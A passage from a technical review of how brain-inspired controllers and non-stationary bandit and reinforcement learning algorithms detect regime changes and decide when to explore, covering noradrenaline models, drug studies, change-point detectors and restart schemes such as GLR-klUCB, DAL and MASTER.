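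The product falls below its starting value on the fourth trial, which is roughly when this controller begins to treat a disturbance as a lasting change. With half as much conflict ($K=0.5$), the product falls below its starting value on the eighth trial. A stronger signal shortens the wait, as it does with CUSUM, but this rule has no alarm threshold, and exploration increases smoothly.

If conflict disappears after ten fully conflicted trials, the product is still only about 0.12 ten trials later and 0.19 after thirty, so the agent stays more exploratory for much longer than the conflict lasted. By then the fast average no longer reflects the conflict, but the slow average still does.

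Reward affects $C$ less than conflict does. A perfect performer in this task earns 1 on every second trial, so $R$ is about 0.5 and $\sigma(R)$ is about 0.95. If it keeps responding to the old target after a reversal, $R$ drifts down to −0.05 and $\sigma(R)$ to 0.43. Losing all reward therefore cuts $C$ by about half, whereas thirty conflicted trials cut $C$ by a factor of 28.

Conflict is never negative, so in the formula as printed, $1-\sigma(K_L)$ cannot exceed 0.5, and neither can $C$. But in the equations for the locus coeruleus, the fully phasic mode corresponds to $C=1$. Either the simulated locus coeruleus never reached that mode, or the simulations used a scaling that the paper does not give.

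A related formula in Cohen and colleagues' review replaces conflict with utility, the balance of rewards and costs:

$$\text{engagement} = \bigl(1-L(u_S)\bigr)\,L(u_L), \qquad L(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $u_S$ and $u_L$ are short-term and long-term utility. A momentary lapse in a successful task ($u_S=-3$, $u_L=3$) gives an engagement of 0.91, as the theory intends. But steady success, with both utilities at 3, gives 0.045, exactly the same as steady failure with both at −3. Taken literally, the formula would make an agent abandon a task that was going perfectly.

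### What the simulations found

McClure and colleagues first ran the network with dopamine learning alone. Each run had six blocks of 50 presentations of each bar, and the bars swapped roles between blocks. They ran the model 100 times at each response threshold and ignored the first block of each run, in which the network had no earlier learning to overcome.

Without noradrenaline, the network could not both discover a new target quickly and respond accurately. After a reversal, it discovered the new target only when noise pushed the correct response unit over the threshold. A low threshold made this happen sooner, but the network kept responding to the wrong bar even after it had learned the task. A high threshold prevented most of these errors but slowed discovery.

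The noradrenaline controller made almost no difference at low thresholds, where noise already produced plenty of responses. At high thresholds, it greatly shortened the time the network took to find the new target while keeping its error rate low. McClure and colleagues measured this time by fitting an exponential curve to the probability of a correct response. With the controller, the curve's time constant stayed fairly short even as the threshold rose.

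McClure and colleagues compared the full model only with the same network without noradrenaline, so the simulations do not establish that two averages of conflict work better than a simpler trigger, such as a fall in reward. They also describe the model's resemblance to monkey behaviour as qualitative.

One of the two main limitations they name is that the rule works only for rewards of about the size used in this task. If each success earned 10 instead of 1, a perfect performer's average would be 5, and a 90% loss would reduce $\sigma(R)$ only from 1.00 to 0.95. They suggest that learning the average reward could solve this.

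The model's other limitation is that it explores by making responses more random, without favouring actions it knows little about. This hardly matters with two possible responses, but they expect that with many, fast learning may need something like the exploration bonuses in Sutton's Dyna-Q+. Cohen and colleagues note that people may not use such bonuses much either. In a gambling task with four slot machines whose payouts drifted, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2006) found that random choice weighted by estimated value fitted people's behaviour best, with no sign of a bonus for uncertainty.

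The controller also detects a problem only if it affects reward or conflict. In Sutton's shortcut maze, neither would have signalled that a better route had opened. The rule has no safety limit either. It treats a harmful response only as a lower reward, and a long run of failures makes the agent's behaviour more random even if some of the possible responses are harmful.

Carrere and Alexandre (2016), in *A System-Level Model of Noradrenergic Function*, argue that higher gain may not produce exploration in a larger network. A new stimulus may become more active, but strong learned connections can still trigger the habitual action. In their model, noradrenaline also weakens the learned associations, by up to half. Its level depends on the difference between the average rewards over the last 3 trials and the last 30. After a long successful period, three failures in a row bring these averages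 to 0 and 0.9, which is close to the maximum difference. The model therefore reacts strongly to a disturbance that would lead to perseverance under McClure and colleagues' rule. Its signal also fades if failure continues, because after 30 failures both averages are zero.

Carrere and Alexandre tested their model on 100 simulated reversals, with 40 trials before each reversal and 40 after. The model adapted faster with noradrenaline than without, but took longer over each decision just after the reversal.

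### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

A task can be difficult without having changed. If conflict stays at 0.3 because the stimuli are always hard to tell apart, McClure and colleagues' conflict product settles at 0.12, half its value without conflict, and the agent keeps exploring unnecessarily. To avoid this, a controller needs an estimate of the task's normal level of error.

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, focus on the distinction between expected and unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty comes from the known unreliability of a familiar situation, such as a weather forecast that is wrong about one day in ten. Unexpected uncertainty arises when observations strongly violate the current model of the situation, such as when the forecasts suddenly get much worse. Yu and Dayan propose that the neuromodulator acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty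 and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty.

Their example is a task in which several coloured arrows appear before a target. One colour predicts on which side the target will appear, but not perfectly, and the other arrows point at random. Without warning, the experimenter can change both the predictive colour and its reliability. When the arrow that a person trusts points to the wrong side, the person has to decide whether this was an ordinary error or whether another colour has taken over. Yu and Dayan's model assumes a change if

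$$NE > \frac{ACh}{0.5+ACh},$$

where $ACh$ is the estimated probability that the trusted arrow is wrong in the current context, and $NE$ expresses doubt that it is still the right arrow to follow.

Bayes' rule gives the same threshold if $NE$ is the probability, before the latest error, that the context has changed. An arrow that no longer matters is wrong half the time, and one that still matters is wrong with probability $ACh$. After an error, a change is the more likely explanation if $0.5\,NE > ACh\,(1-NE)$, which rearranges to the inequality above.

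The threshold rises with the amount of noise the agent expects. It is about 0.02 for an arrow that is wrong 1% of the time, 0.23 for one that is wrong 15% of the time and 0.38 at 30%. A single surprise may therefore be enough for the agent to abandon a very reliable arrow, but it tolerates more errors from an unreliable one. Yu and Dayan simulated three contexts of 200 trials each, with error rates of 1%, 30% and 15%. The noradrenaline signal usually rose when the context changed. It also produced some false alarms, mostly when the arrow was unreliable and several chance errors came close together.

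The model also reproduces the result of an experiment in which rats had to switch from spatial to visual cues in a maze. Rats that received idazoxan, a drug that raises noradrenaline levels, learned the new rule faster, as did simulated rats with noradrenaline 10% above normal. In change-detection terms, the drug lowers the alarm threshold. Yu and Dayan stress that the treated rats are not better learners in general. Normal rats switch slowly because they assume, usually correctly, that rules seldom change, and treated rats may do worse where that assumption holds.

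Yu and Dayan's model infers what has changed but does not specify how much to explore. Cohen and colleagues leave open how the model's uncertainty signals should be combined with measures of utility.

### Tests in people and animals

Researchers often use pupil size as an indirect measure of noradrenaline in people. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren et al., 2017) cites two such studies. In one, pupil size between trials predicted when people would abandon a task. In the other, people's pupils were larger before exploratory choices in a four-option gambling task. Both results fit the adaptive gain theory, but neither shows that noradrenaline causes exploration.

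Drug experiments test causation more directly. In the double-blind experiment in *The role of the noradrenergic system in the exploration–exploitation trade-off* (Jepma et al., 2010), 52 students received a single dose of reboxetine (18 people), citalopram (16) or a placebo (18). Reboxetine raises noradrenaline levels, and citalopram raises serotonin levels. If the theory is right, the reboxetine group should have explored more and given up sooner.

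In the first task, participants judged which of two tones was higher. Each correct answer made the next trial worth more points but halved the difference in pitch. Before any trial, participants could abandon the series and start a new, easy one. The second task was a 300-trial gambling game with four slot machines whose average payouts drifted independently. A reinforcement learning model classified each choice as exploitative or exploratory.

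Reboxetine had no detectable effect on exploration in either task. The average number of trials before an escape did not differ between the groups. In the gambling game, exploratory choices made up 27% of the total with reboxetine, 32% with citalopram and 28% with placebo, but the differences were not statistically significant. Reboxetine was active, since people who took it did worse on a tracking test, made slower eye movements and had larger pupils.

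Jepma and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that noradrenaline might affect how fast people learn rather than how randomly they choose, or that it might promote exploration outside the current task. Neither task included an abrupt regime change. Payouts and difficulty changed gradually, and the participants knew the rules throughout. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that more noradrenaline always means more exploration, but weaker evidence about what happens after a sudden reversal. In rats and monkeys, drugs that raise noradrenaline levels have improved reversal learning and shifts of attention, though Jepma and colleagues point out that faster learning could also explain these improvements.

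Later drug studies have not settled the matter. Warren and colleagues used atomoxetine, which also raises noradrenaline levels. *Noradrenergic modulation of learning noise in value-based decision making*, an entry in the Dutch medical research register Onderzoek met mensen, describes the evidence as conflicting and notes that atomoxetine had a pronounced effect on exploration, but not the one the theory predicted. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021) used propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors. Their result was closer to the theory, because propranolol reduced one kind of exploration, in which people ignore everything they know about the options and choose at random.

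Yu and Dayan's account has some support from a drug study that Louise Marshall and colleagues published in 2016. Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty* quotes the study's conclusions. The researchers link noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes in the environment, and acetylcholine to the balance between attributing a surprise to chance and to a new context.

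*Dopamine and Norepinephrine Differentially Mediate the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024) compared the two neuromodulators in male and female mice choosing between two options with changing payoffs. The study tested four drugs, one to raise and one to lower the activity of each system, and each mouse served as its own control across sessions. More dopamine activity reduced exploration and less increased it, while the effect of the noradrenaline drugs depended on sex. In learning models fitted to the choices, dopamine appeared to change the randomness of decisions and noradrenaline the sensitivity to outcomes. Adaptive gain theory would suggest that noradrenaline controls the randomness.

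Anatomy also complicates the idea of a single exploration signal for the whole brain. Buccino, Arshadi and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus norepinephrine neurons*, traced individual neurons in mice and found that each connects largely to a subset of brain regions, so different regions might receive different signals at the same time. Engineers can still use the control rules, but they need separate evidence that the rules are useful in machines.

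### Learning agents built on the theory

Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, combined Yu and Dayan's two kinds of uncertainty with an earlier proposal by Kenji Doya. In 2002, Doya had matched noradrenaline to the randomness of an agent's choices and acetylcholine to its learning rate. Their Doya-DaYu agent trains several copies of a value estimator. The variance between the copies' estimates, $\mathcal{E}$, measures how much the agent has yet to learn and stands for unexpected uncertainty. A separate estimate, $\mathcal{A}$, measures the noise in the rewards themselves. The agent sets its learning rate α and chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ as follows:

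$$\alpha=\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}+\mathcal{A}}, \qquad \pi(a)\propto e^{\beta Q(a)}, \qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\langle\mathcal{E}\rangle}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $\langle\mathcal{E}\rangle$ is the average of $\mathcal{E}$ over all actions. If two actions have estimated values that differ by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when $\langle\mathcal{E}\rangle$ is 1, and almost always picks it when $\langle\mathcal{E}\rangle$ is 0.1. The agent therefore explores more when the copies disagree and less as they converge. Noisy rewards alone slow learning but do not directly make choices more random. A rule based on conflict does not make this distinction.

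Lee and colleagues tested the agent on simulated bandit problems with five actions. At each regime change, they drew a new mean and noise level for every action. Over 210 runs, the agent's learning rate and the randomness of its choices jumped after each change and then declined. They compared the agent with two standard methods, a discounted confidence-bound rule and random choice weighted by value. The agent lost more reward than either method at the start of a new regime but had lower total losses by the end. Versions that received the true uncertainties did better, so estimating them is a weak point of the agent. Lee and colleagues propose a version for deep neural networks but report no test of it. They set no limit on how bad an action the agent may try.

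In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, Tiwari (2025) applies similar ideas to PPO, a widely used method for training neural network policies. One signal, stress, is a running average of disappointments, which are outcomes that were worse than predicted. It raises the learning rate to at most six times its normal value. A second signal, curiosity, is the running prediction error of a model of the environment. It controls the size of the entropy bonus.

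Surprisingly, the exploration bonus rises when the model predicts well, so that a "bored" agent tries new things, and falls when the model's errors grow. After a regime change that increases these errors, the EILS agent would therefore learn faster but have less incentive to explore, whereas under the adaptive gain theory it should explore more.

In the main experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a simulated cart. After 500 episodes, Tiwari raised gravity from 9.8 to 30 and doubled the pole's mass. The EILS agent recovered in an average of 45 episodes over five runs, while standard PPO never did. The comparison gave EILS an advantage, because the standard agent's learning rate had decayed almost to zero before the change. However, a version of EILS without the stress signal also failed to recover, which suggests that the faster learning did help. Tiwari reports that another baseline took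 more than 800 episodes to recover, which is hard to reconcile with 1,000-episode runs that had only 500 episodes after the change. Tiwari also describes a task with reversed rewards, much like the monkeys' task, but gives no results for it.

Tiwari warns that an agent whose stress response is too strong could mistake ordinary noise for a change. EILS caps the learning rate and the size of each policy update, which keeps training numerically stable but does not restrict the agent's actions. The agent failed in the first five episodes after the change in gravity, but these failures were harmless because the pole was simulated.

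## Bandit algorithms that restart after an alarm

Researchers have tested the brain-inspired controllers mainly in simulation. For multi-armed bandits, the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, they can also prove limits on the reward that an agent loses after a regime change. A bandit has one state and a fixed set of actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each round the agent plays one arm and receives a random reward, but it does not see what the other arms would have given. With only one state, dynamic regret is the gap between the current average reward of the best arm and that of the arm the agent plays, summed over all rounds. Bandits began as a model of clinical trials, with one arm per treatment, and bandit algorithms now also choose news articles and advertisements.

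### How an improvement goes unnoticed

The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) plays the arm with the highest sum of average reward and an uncertainty bonus, $c\sqrt{\ln t/N_a}$, where $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has played arm $a$ up to round $t$. If the arms' reward distributions don't change, the rule works very well because it soon plays the inferior arms only rarely.

Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. With $c=\sqrt2$ and ignoring noise, UCB plays the worse arm about 160 times in the first 10,000 rounds. By then it returns to that arm only about once every 300 rounds, and after a million rounds only about once every 40,000. If the worse arm's mean reward rises to 0.9 at that point, the agent may not detect the change for tens of thousands of rounds, which is the same problem as in the shortcut maze.

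Old data also delay the response to a decline. If the better arm drops to 0.3 after 10,000 plays at 0.8, its average falls to 0.5 only after another 15,000 plays.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) shows that any algorithm with low regret in an unchanging problem has high regret in some similar problem that changes. If its regret over $T$ rounds of the unchanging problem is $R$, there is a similar problem with at most two changes in which its regret is at least a constant times $T/R$. UCB's regret in an unchanging problem grows only like $\ln T$, so its regret in the changed problem can be as large as $T/\ln T$, which is almost linear in $T$. To keep both regrets small, an agent has to accept about $\sqrt T$ in each, and must therefore keep playing arms that look bad.

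### The detect-and-restart loop

Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, combined a change detector with klUCB, a refinement of UCB for rewards between 0 and 1. They called the result GLR-klUCB. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, turned the idea into a general procedure that accepts many different bandit algorithms and detectors. Both run the same loop:

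1. At regular intervals, the agent probes by playing every arm once, whatever its record.
2. In all other rounds, the bandit algorithm chooses the arm.
3. After each reward, the detector tests the record of the arm just played.
4. If the detector raises an alarm, the agent discards its records and the bandit algorithm starts again.

The detector is a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. Unlike CUSUM, it needs neither the old nor the new distribution. It splits an arm's $n$ rewards at every possible point $s$ and compares the averages on either side with the overall average:

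$$G_n=\max_{1\le s<n}\Bigl[s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\Bigr],$$

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\,\bigl(\ln p-\ln q\bigr)+(1-p)\,\bigl(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\bigr).$$

Here $\hat\mu_{1:s}$ is the average of the first $s$ rewards. The score is high when two separate averages fit the rewards much better than a single one. For practical use, Besson and colleagues recommend an alarm threshold of $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the intended probability of a false alarm.

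For example, suppose an arm averages 0.3 over 100 plays and then rises to 0.8, in a run of $T = 20{,}000$ rounds with $\delta=1/\sqrt{T}$. Without noise, the score is 4.8 after 10 new plays and 8.8 after 20, and it passes the threshold of about 12.3 on the 31st. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 would take only 8 new plays to detect. Scanning every split is slow, so Besson and colleagues ran the test every ten rounds and tried every fifth split, which had a negligible effect on regret.

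A global restart discards the records of all arms, and a local restart discards only those of the arm that triggered the alarm. Local restarts save the agent from relearning arms that have not changed, but if all arms changed together, the other records stay out of date until each arm triggers an alarm. Besson and colleagues found neither clearly better. Huang and colleagues chose global restarts, arguing that selective ones help only if the designer knows something about the changes to expect.

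Both algorithms explore more after an alarm because resetting the counts $N_a$ to zero makes the uncertainty bonuses large again. Neither has a separate rule for how much to explore, and the extra exploration fades as the counts grow. In the two-arm example, UCB plays the worse arm about 77 times in the first 1,000 rounds after a restart. Without a restart, it would have played that arm about three times in the 1,000 rounds after round 10,000.

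The loop also treats temporary disturbances no differently from lasting changes. An agent that uses one arm constantly collects 31 rewards from it in 31 rounds, so a disturbance of that length can make the agent discard everything it has learned. If the agent probes a neglected arm only every 200 rounds, a 150-round disturbance on that arm affects at most one probe.

### The price of probing

Let α be the share of rounds that the agent spends on probing. With 10 arms and α = 5%, it probes each arm every 200 rounds, so a test that needs ten new samples of a neglected arm takes about 2,000 rounds. More frequent probing shortens the delay but wastes more rounds on inferior arms.

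If $N$ changes occur in $T$ rounds, there are $A$ arms and the test needs $d$ samples, the number of rounds lost is at most about

$$\alpha T + N\,\frac{A\,d}{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the cost of probing and the second the cost of delay. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{N A d}{T}}, \qquad \text{rounds lost}\approx 2\sqrt{N A d\,T}.$$

The table applies this to 10 arms, 10 changes, 100,000 rounds and ten samples per test.

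| Probing rate | Delay per change | Rounds lost to probing | Rounds lost to delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

These are worst cases, in which every change concerns a neglected arm and every lost round incurs the maximum loss. With four times as many changes, the best probing rate doubles and so does the loss. If the run is four times as long with the same number of changes, the best probing rate halves, the total loss doubles, and the loss per round halves.

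The number of samples that a good test needs grows like $\ln T$, because a longer run offers more opportunities for false alarms. It also grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as many samples. For changes above a fixed minimum size, Huang and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{A\,N\,T\ln T}.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than $\sqrt{A N T}$, so the rate can improve by at most a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

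The best α depends on $N$, which the agent does not know in advance. Both papers use the number of alarms so far in its place. In the $k$-th interval between restarts, the probing rate is proportional to $\sqrt{kA\ln T/T}$, so it rises with each restart.

Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, instead probe less often as each regime goes on. The gap between probing sessions grows with the square root of the time since the last restart. With ten arms and the tuning parameter set to 1, the share of rounds spent probing falls from about 8% at 100 rounds after a restart to 1% at 10,000. They designed the method for restless bandits, whose arms change state even when nobody plays them, and these routine changes can easily cause false alarms.

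The proofs for GLR-klUCB and Huang and colleagues' procedure assume that changes are at least about $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ rounds apart, so that the test can collect enough samples. In Besson and colleagues' two main test problems, this condition would hold only for runs much longer than 100,000 rounds. The algorithms worked well anyway. In Huang and colleagues' simulations of 100,000 rounds with five arms, their best combination had a regret of 972 when regimes lasted about 10,000 rounds on average, compared with 8,541 for plain klUCB. With regimes of only 32 rounds, their detectors detected at most 6% of the changes, but regret was still well below that of the plain algorithms.

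It is less clear how much the probing contributed to these results. Successful detections took only about 25 rounds on average, but under the formula the agent at first probes each arm only about once every 4,200 rounds, so most alarms must have come from arms that the bandit algorithm was playing anyway. In a direct comparison over ten million rounds, regret averaged 20,729 with probing and 22,260 without. Huang and colleagues take this as support for probing in long runs, but they ran only 20 trials of each version, and the difference is smaller than the spread between trials. The need for probing is much better established in theory than in experiments.

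Regret also measures a probe only by the reward it loses. In a clinical trial, each probe of a discarded treatment means giving a patient a treatment that looks worse than the alternative. These algorithms do not limit how bad a probed arm may be, and a limit relative to a baseline policy would need a separate mechanism.

### Forgetting without an alarm

Older methods have no change detector and forget past rewards at a steady rate. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor γ slightly below 1 in each round. Sliding-window UCB uses only the rewards from the last τ rounds. Both keep exploring automatically because the evidence about a neglected arm fades, which raises its uncertainty bonus until the agent tries it again.

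The best rate of forgetting depends on how often the environment changes. Garivier and Moulines' analysis gives a window of $\tau=2\sqrt{T\ln T/N}$. For $T=20{,}000$ rounds with $N=4$ changes, the window is about 445 rounds, although each regime lasts 4,000. The agent therefore discards most of what it learns about a regime before the regime ends.

*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that the sliding window did slightly better than discounting in Garivier and Moulines' own experiments. *Agent57* (2020) uses a simplified sliding-window UCB, with some random choices added, in a larger system, a deep reinforcement learning agent for Atari games.

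Besson and colleagues compared both methods with GLR-klUCB, using klUCB as the underlying rule throughout. The table gives the regret after 20,000 rounds. The first two problems have three arms and four changes, and the last column averages over thousands of randomly generated problems with five arms.

| Algorithm | One arm changes at a time | All arms change together | Random problems |
|---|---|---|---|
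| Plain klUCB | 998 | 541 | 515 |
| Discounted | 581 | 591 | 1,022 |
| Sliding window | 465 | 457 | 826 |
| GLR-klUCB, global restarts | 460 | 443 | 611 |
| GLR-klUCB, local restarts | 465 | 447 | 691 |
| klUCB restarted at the true change times | 84 | 95 | not reported |

In the first two problems, the sliding window nearly matched GLR-klUCB but, unlike GLR-klUCB, it was given the number of changes. In the random problems, plain klUCB beat all four methods designed for changing environments. Besson and colleagues suggest that the best arm stayed the same throughout some of these problems, so probing and forgetting were wasted effort. When they cut probing to a tenth of its earlier level, GLR-klUCB's regret fell to 252 with global restarts and 284 with local ones, about half that of plain klUCB.

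Detectors therefore seem the better choice for abrupt changes between long regimes, provided that they probe sparingly. For gradual drift, the better choice seems to depend on its speed. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its detect-and-restart method, DAL, with WeightUCB, a discounting method that was given the true amount of variation. The reward parameters drifted at random in three models of how rewards depend on actions. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB's regret was 3.4 times DAL's in one model and 7.3 times in another. With faster drift, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three. Slow drift leaves rewards almost stationary over the agent's recent experience, whereas fast drift makes the estimates obsolete before the detector has enough evidence to restart.

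### Which changes deserve a restart

GLR-klUCB restarts whenever it detects a change in any arm, even when a bad arm has only become slightly worse. Such a restart triggers a burst of exploration that has no benefit.

*Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) proposed AdSwitch, the first algorithm with a nearly optimal regret bound that did not require tuning to the number of changes. AdSwitch eliminates clearly inferior arms but occasionally checks them again. For each check, it picks a size of change Δ at random and plays the arm about $1/\Delta^2$ times in a row, which is enough to reveal a change of that size. Up to a constant factor, a check for a change of 0.5 takes 4 plays and a check for 0.1 takes 100. AdSwitch makes the longer checks for small changes less often, because missing a small change adds less regret.

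Despite this careful design, AdSwitch performed poorly in a test by Besson and colleagues. Over 5,000 rounds, a simplified version had a regret of 1,339, compared with 270 for plain klUCB. The full version was too slow to run because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of rounds.

Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only changes that make a restart worthwhile. Their definition starts from the regret of a single arm. Arm $a$ has significant regret between rounds $s_1$ and $s_2$ if

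$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2}\bigl(\mu^*_t-\mu_t(a)\bigr)\ \ge\ \sqrt{A\,(s_2-s_1)},$$

where $\mu_t(a)$ is the arm's average reward in round $t$ and $\mu^*_t$ is that of the best arm. A significant shift occurs once every arm has had significant regret at some time since the last such shift. As long as one arm remains acceptable throughout, the agent can simply keep playing it, however much the others change. Suk and Kpotufe's regret bound has the familiar form, apart from logarithmic factors, but $N$ now counts only significant shifts.

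The right-hand side is roughly what an agent would lose by learning the arms afresh over the same period. With ten arms, a gap of 0.5 becomes significant after about 40 rounds and a gap of 0.1 after about 1,000. A disturbance therefore counts as lasting once the agent has lost as much reward by tolerating it as it would lose in a new search. The waiting time follows from the number of arms and the size of the gap, whereas the earlier tests against transients required the designer to guess how long disturbances last.

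However, the definition uses the true averages, which the agent can only estimate by playing the arms. Huang and colleagues therefore restart after any detected change. They argue that finding out whether the best arm has changed takes about as much exploration as learning the problem again. Their argument is strongest when the agent knows nothing about the likely changes. If most changes leave the current arm acceptable, as in some of Besson and colleagues' random problems, ignoring them could avoid much of that exploration.

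### Choosing where to probe

Probing every action is impossible when there are thousands of them or a continuous range. DAL extends Huang and colleagues' procedure to such problems by probing only a small set of actions. The designer chooses the set so that any detectable change affects at least one record the detector monitors.

In a linear bandit, each action is a list of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for all actions. If the lists have ten entries, ten suitably chosen actions are enough to reveal any change in the weights, even if the agent can choose among a hundred. Similarly, if the agent picks 3 items out of 12 at a time and sees the reward of each, four probes are enough to cover all 12.

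Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on eleven simulated benchmarks and nine real datasets, including stock prices, click logs and records of COVID-19 treatments. DAL performed best or close to best on all of them, and its gains were largest when regimes were long.

These tests provide little evidence about scheduled probing, though. The formula for the probing rate, as printed, implies that a linear bandit with ten probe actions waits about 165,000 rounds between probing sessions in its first regime, but the runs lasted only 50,000 rounds. Even after eight restarts, the wait would be longer than the run, so the agent would have probed each action once after a restart and never again in that regime. In problems with a limited number of actions, the detector also monitored the bandit algorithm's ordinary plays, which probably supplied most of the evidence.

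A separate experiment on linear bandits tested the probing itself, with a detector that saw only the probes. Normally DAL goes through the probe actions in a fixed rotation. The alternative treats the choice of probe as a bandit problem of its own, in which the payoff is evidence of change. For each probe action $j$, it computes

$$\frac{G_j}{N_j}+s_j\sqrt{\frac{a\ln u}{n_j}}.$$

The first term is the action's GLR score divided by its number of samples since the last restart. The second is an uncertainty bonus, where $s_j$ measures how much the score has fluctuated, $n_j$ is the number of samples in the current block of probes, $u$ is the position in the block and $a$ is a constant. With ten probe actions, a block has 15 probes. The first ten test each action once, and each of the other five goes to the action with the highest index at the time.

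| Rounds | Changes detected, rotation | Changes detected, chosen probes | Regret, rotation | Regret, chosen probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3,055 | 3,083 |
| 200,000 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 8,176 | 7,775 |
| 500,000 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 13,975 | 12,251 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 20,989 | 18,320 |

Choosing the probes led to 6% to 24% more detections than the rotation. It also reduced the average delay from 1,624 to 1,030 rounds in the shortest runs and from 7,482 to 3,288 in the longest. Regret did not improve at 50,000 rounds, where the gain in detections was largest, but it was 13% lower in the longest runs, where the gain was 6%. The shorter delays probably matter more in long runs, where each regime leaves more time to benefit from an early restart. Each average comes from only 10 to 15 runs, and all the runs used the same kind of bandit.

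## Detecting change across many states: MASTER and DARLING

A bandit agent can test any arm in any round, but an agent in a problem with many states first has to reach the state where something may have changed. Suppose a corridor has ten cells, and in each cell one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start. An agent that acts at random reaches the last cell in nine moves with probability 1/512, and then tries a particular action there half the time. A test that needs ten samples of that action therefore takes about 10,000 random episodes, compared with ten rounds in a bandit.

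The agent also has more to monitor, because a regime change may alter the rewards, the transitions between states, or both. Most of the theory concerns episodic problems, in which the agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, each with an average reward and $S$ transition probabilities. A small grid with 40 states, four actions and ten steps therefore has 1,600 average rewards and 64,000 transition probabilities. A change may affect only one of the 1,600 combinations.

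### MASTER: learners on several time scales

MASTER, the algorithm Wei and Luo (2021) present in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, monitors only the agent's reward instead of all these quantities. It wraps around a base algorithm designed for an unchanging environment. A round can be a single bandit choice or a whole episode.

The base algorithm must meet two conditions while the environment stays the same. Its optimistic estimate in each round should be no lower than the average reward of the best policy, and the average gap between these estimates and the rewards received must shrink at a known rate $\rho(t)$, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. If the results violate either condition, the environment has probably changed.

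The second promise is easy to check, because the agent sees both the estimates and the rewards. The first is harder. If a neglected policy becomes the best one, an experienced learner may not try it for a long time, as in the shortcut maze. MASTER therefore keeps starting new copies of the base algorithm, which explore widely because they have no data:

1. MASTER divides time into blocks of $2^n$ rounds, each twice as long as the one before. One copy of the base algorithm covers the whole block.
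2. For every shorter length $2^m$, it divides the block into slots of that length and starts a new copy in each slot with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$.
3. In each round, the copy with the shortest slot chooses the policy and learns from the result. The others pause and resume later.
4. After each round, MASTER runs two tests. If either detects a change, it discards everything and begins again with the shortest block.

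With $\rho(t)=1/\sqrt t$, a block of 1,024 rounds contains on average two copies that last 256 rounds, eight that last 16 and 32 that last a single round, plus copies of intermediate lengths. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly, and longer ones can reveal smaller changes.

Test 1 looks for improvements. When a copy of length $2^m$ finishes, the test compares its average reward with $U$, the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. Test 2 looks for deterioration by comparing the estimates $\tilde g_\tau$ with the rewards $R_\tau$ over the $t$ rounds of the block so far. MASTER restarts if

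$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{\text{copy}} R_\tau - U \ge 9\hat\rho(2^m) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1t\sum_{\text{block}}(\tilde g_\tau-R_\tau)\ge 3\hat\rho(t),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat\rho(t)=6(\log_2 T+1)\ln(T/\delta)\,\rho(t)$$

and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure.

For most kinds of problem, Wei and Luo give a regret bound of order $\sqrt{LT}$ for $L$ regimes over $T$ rounds, and their algorithm doesn't need to know $L$ in advance. For a million rounds and ten regimes, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 3,200. Methods with a fixed window or a fixed restart period achieve at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or about 21,500, even if they know $L$. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which matter a great deal.

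### Can MASTER raise an alarm?

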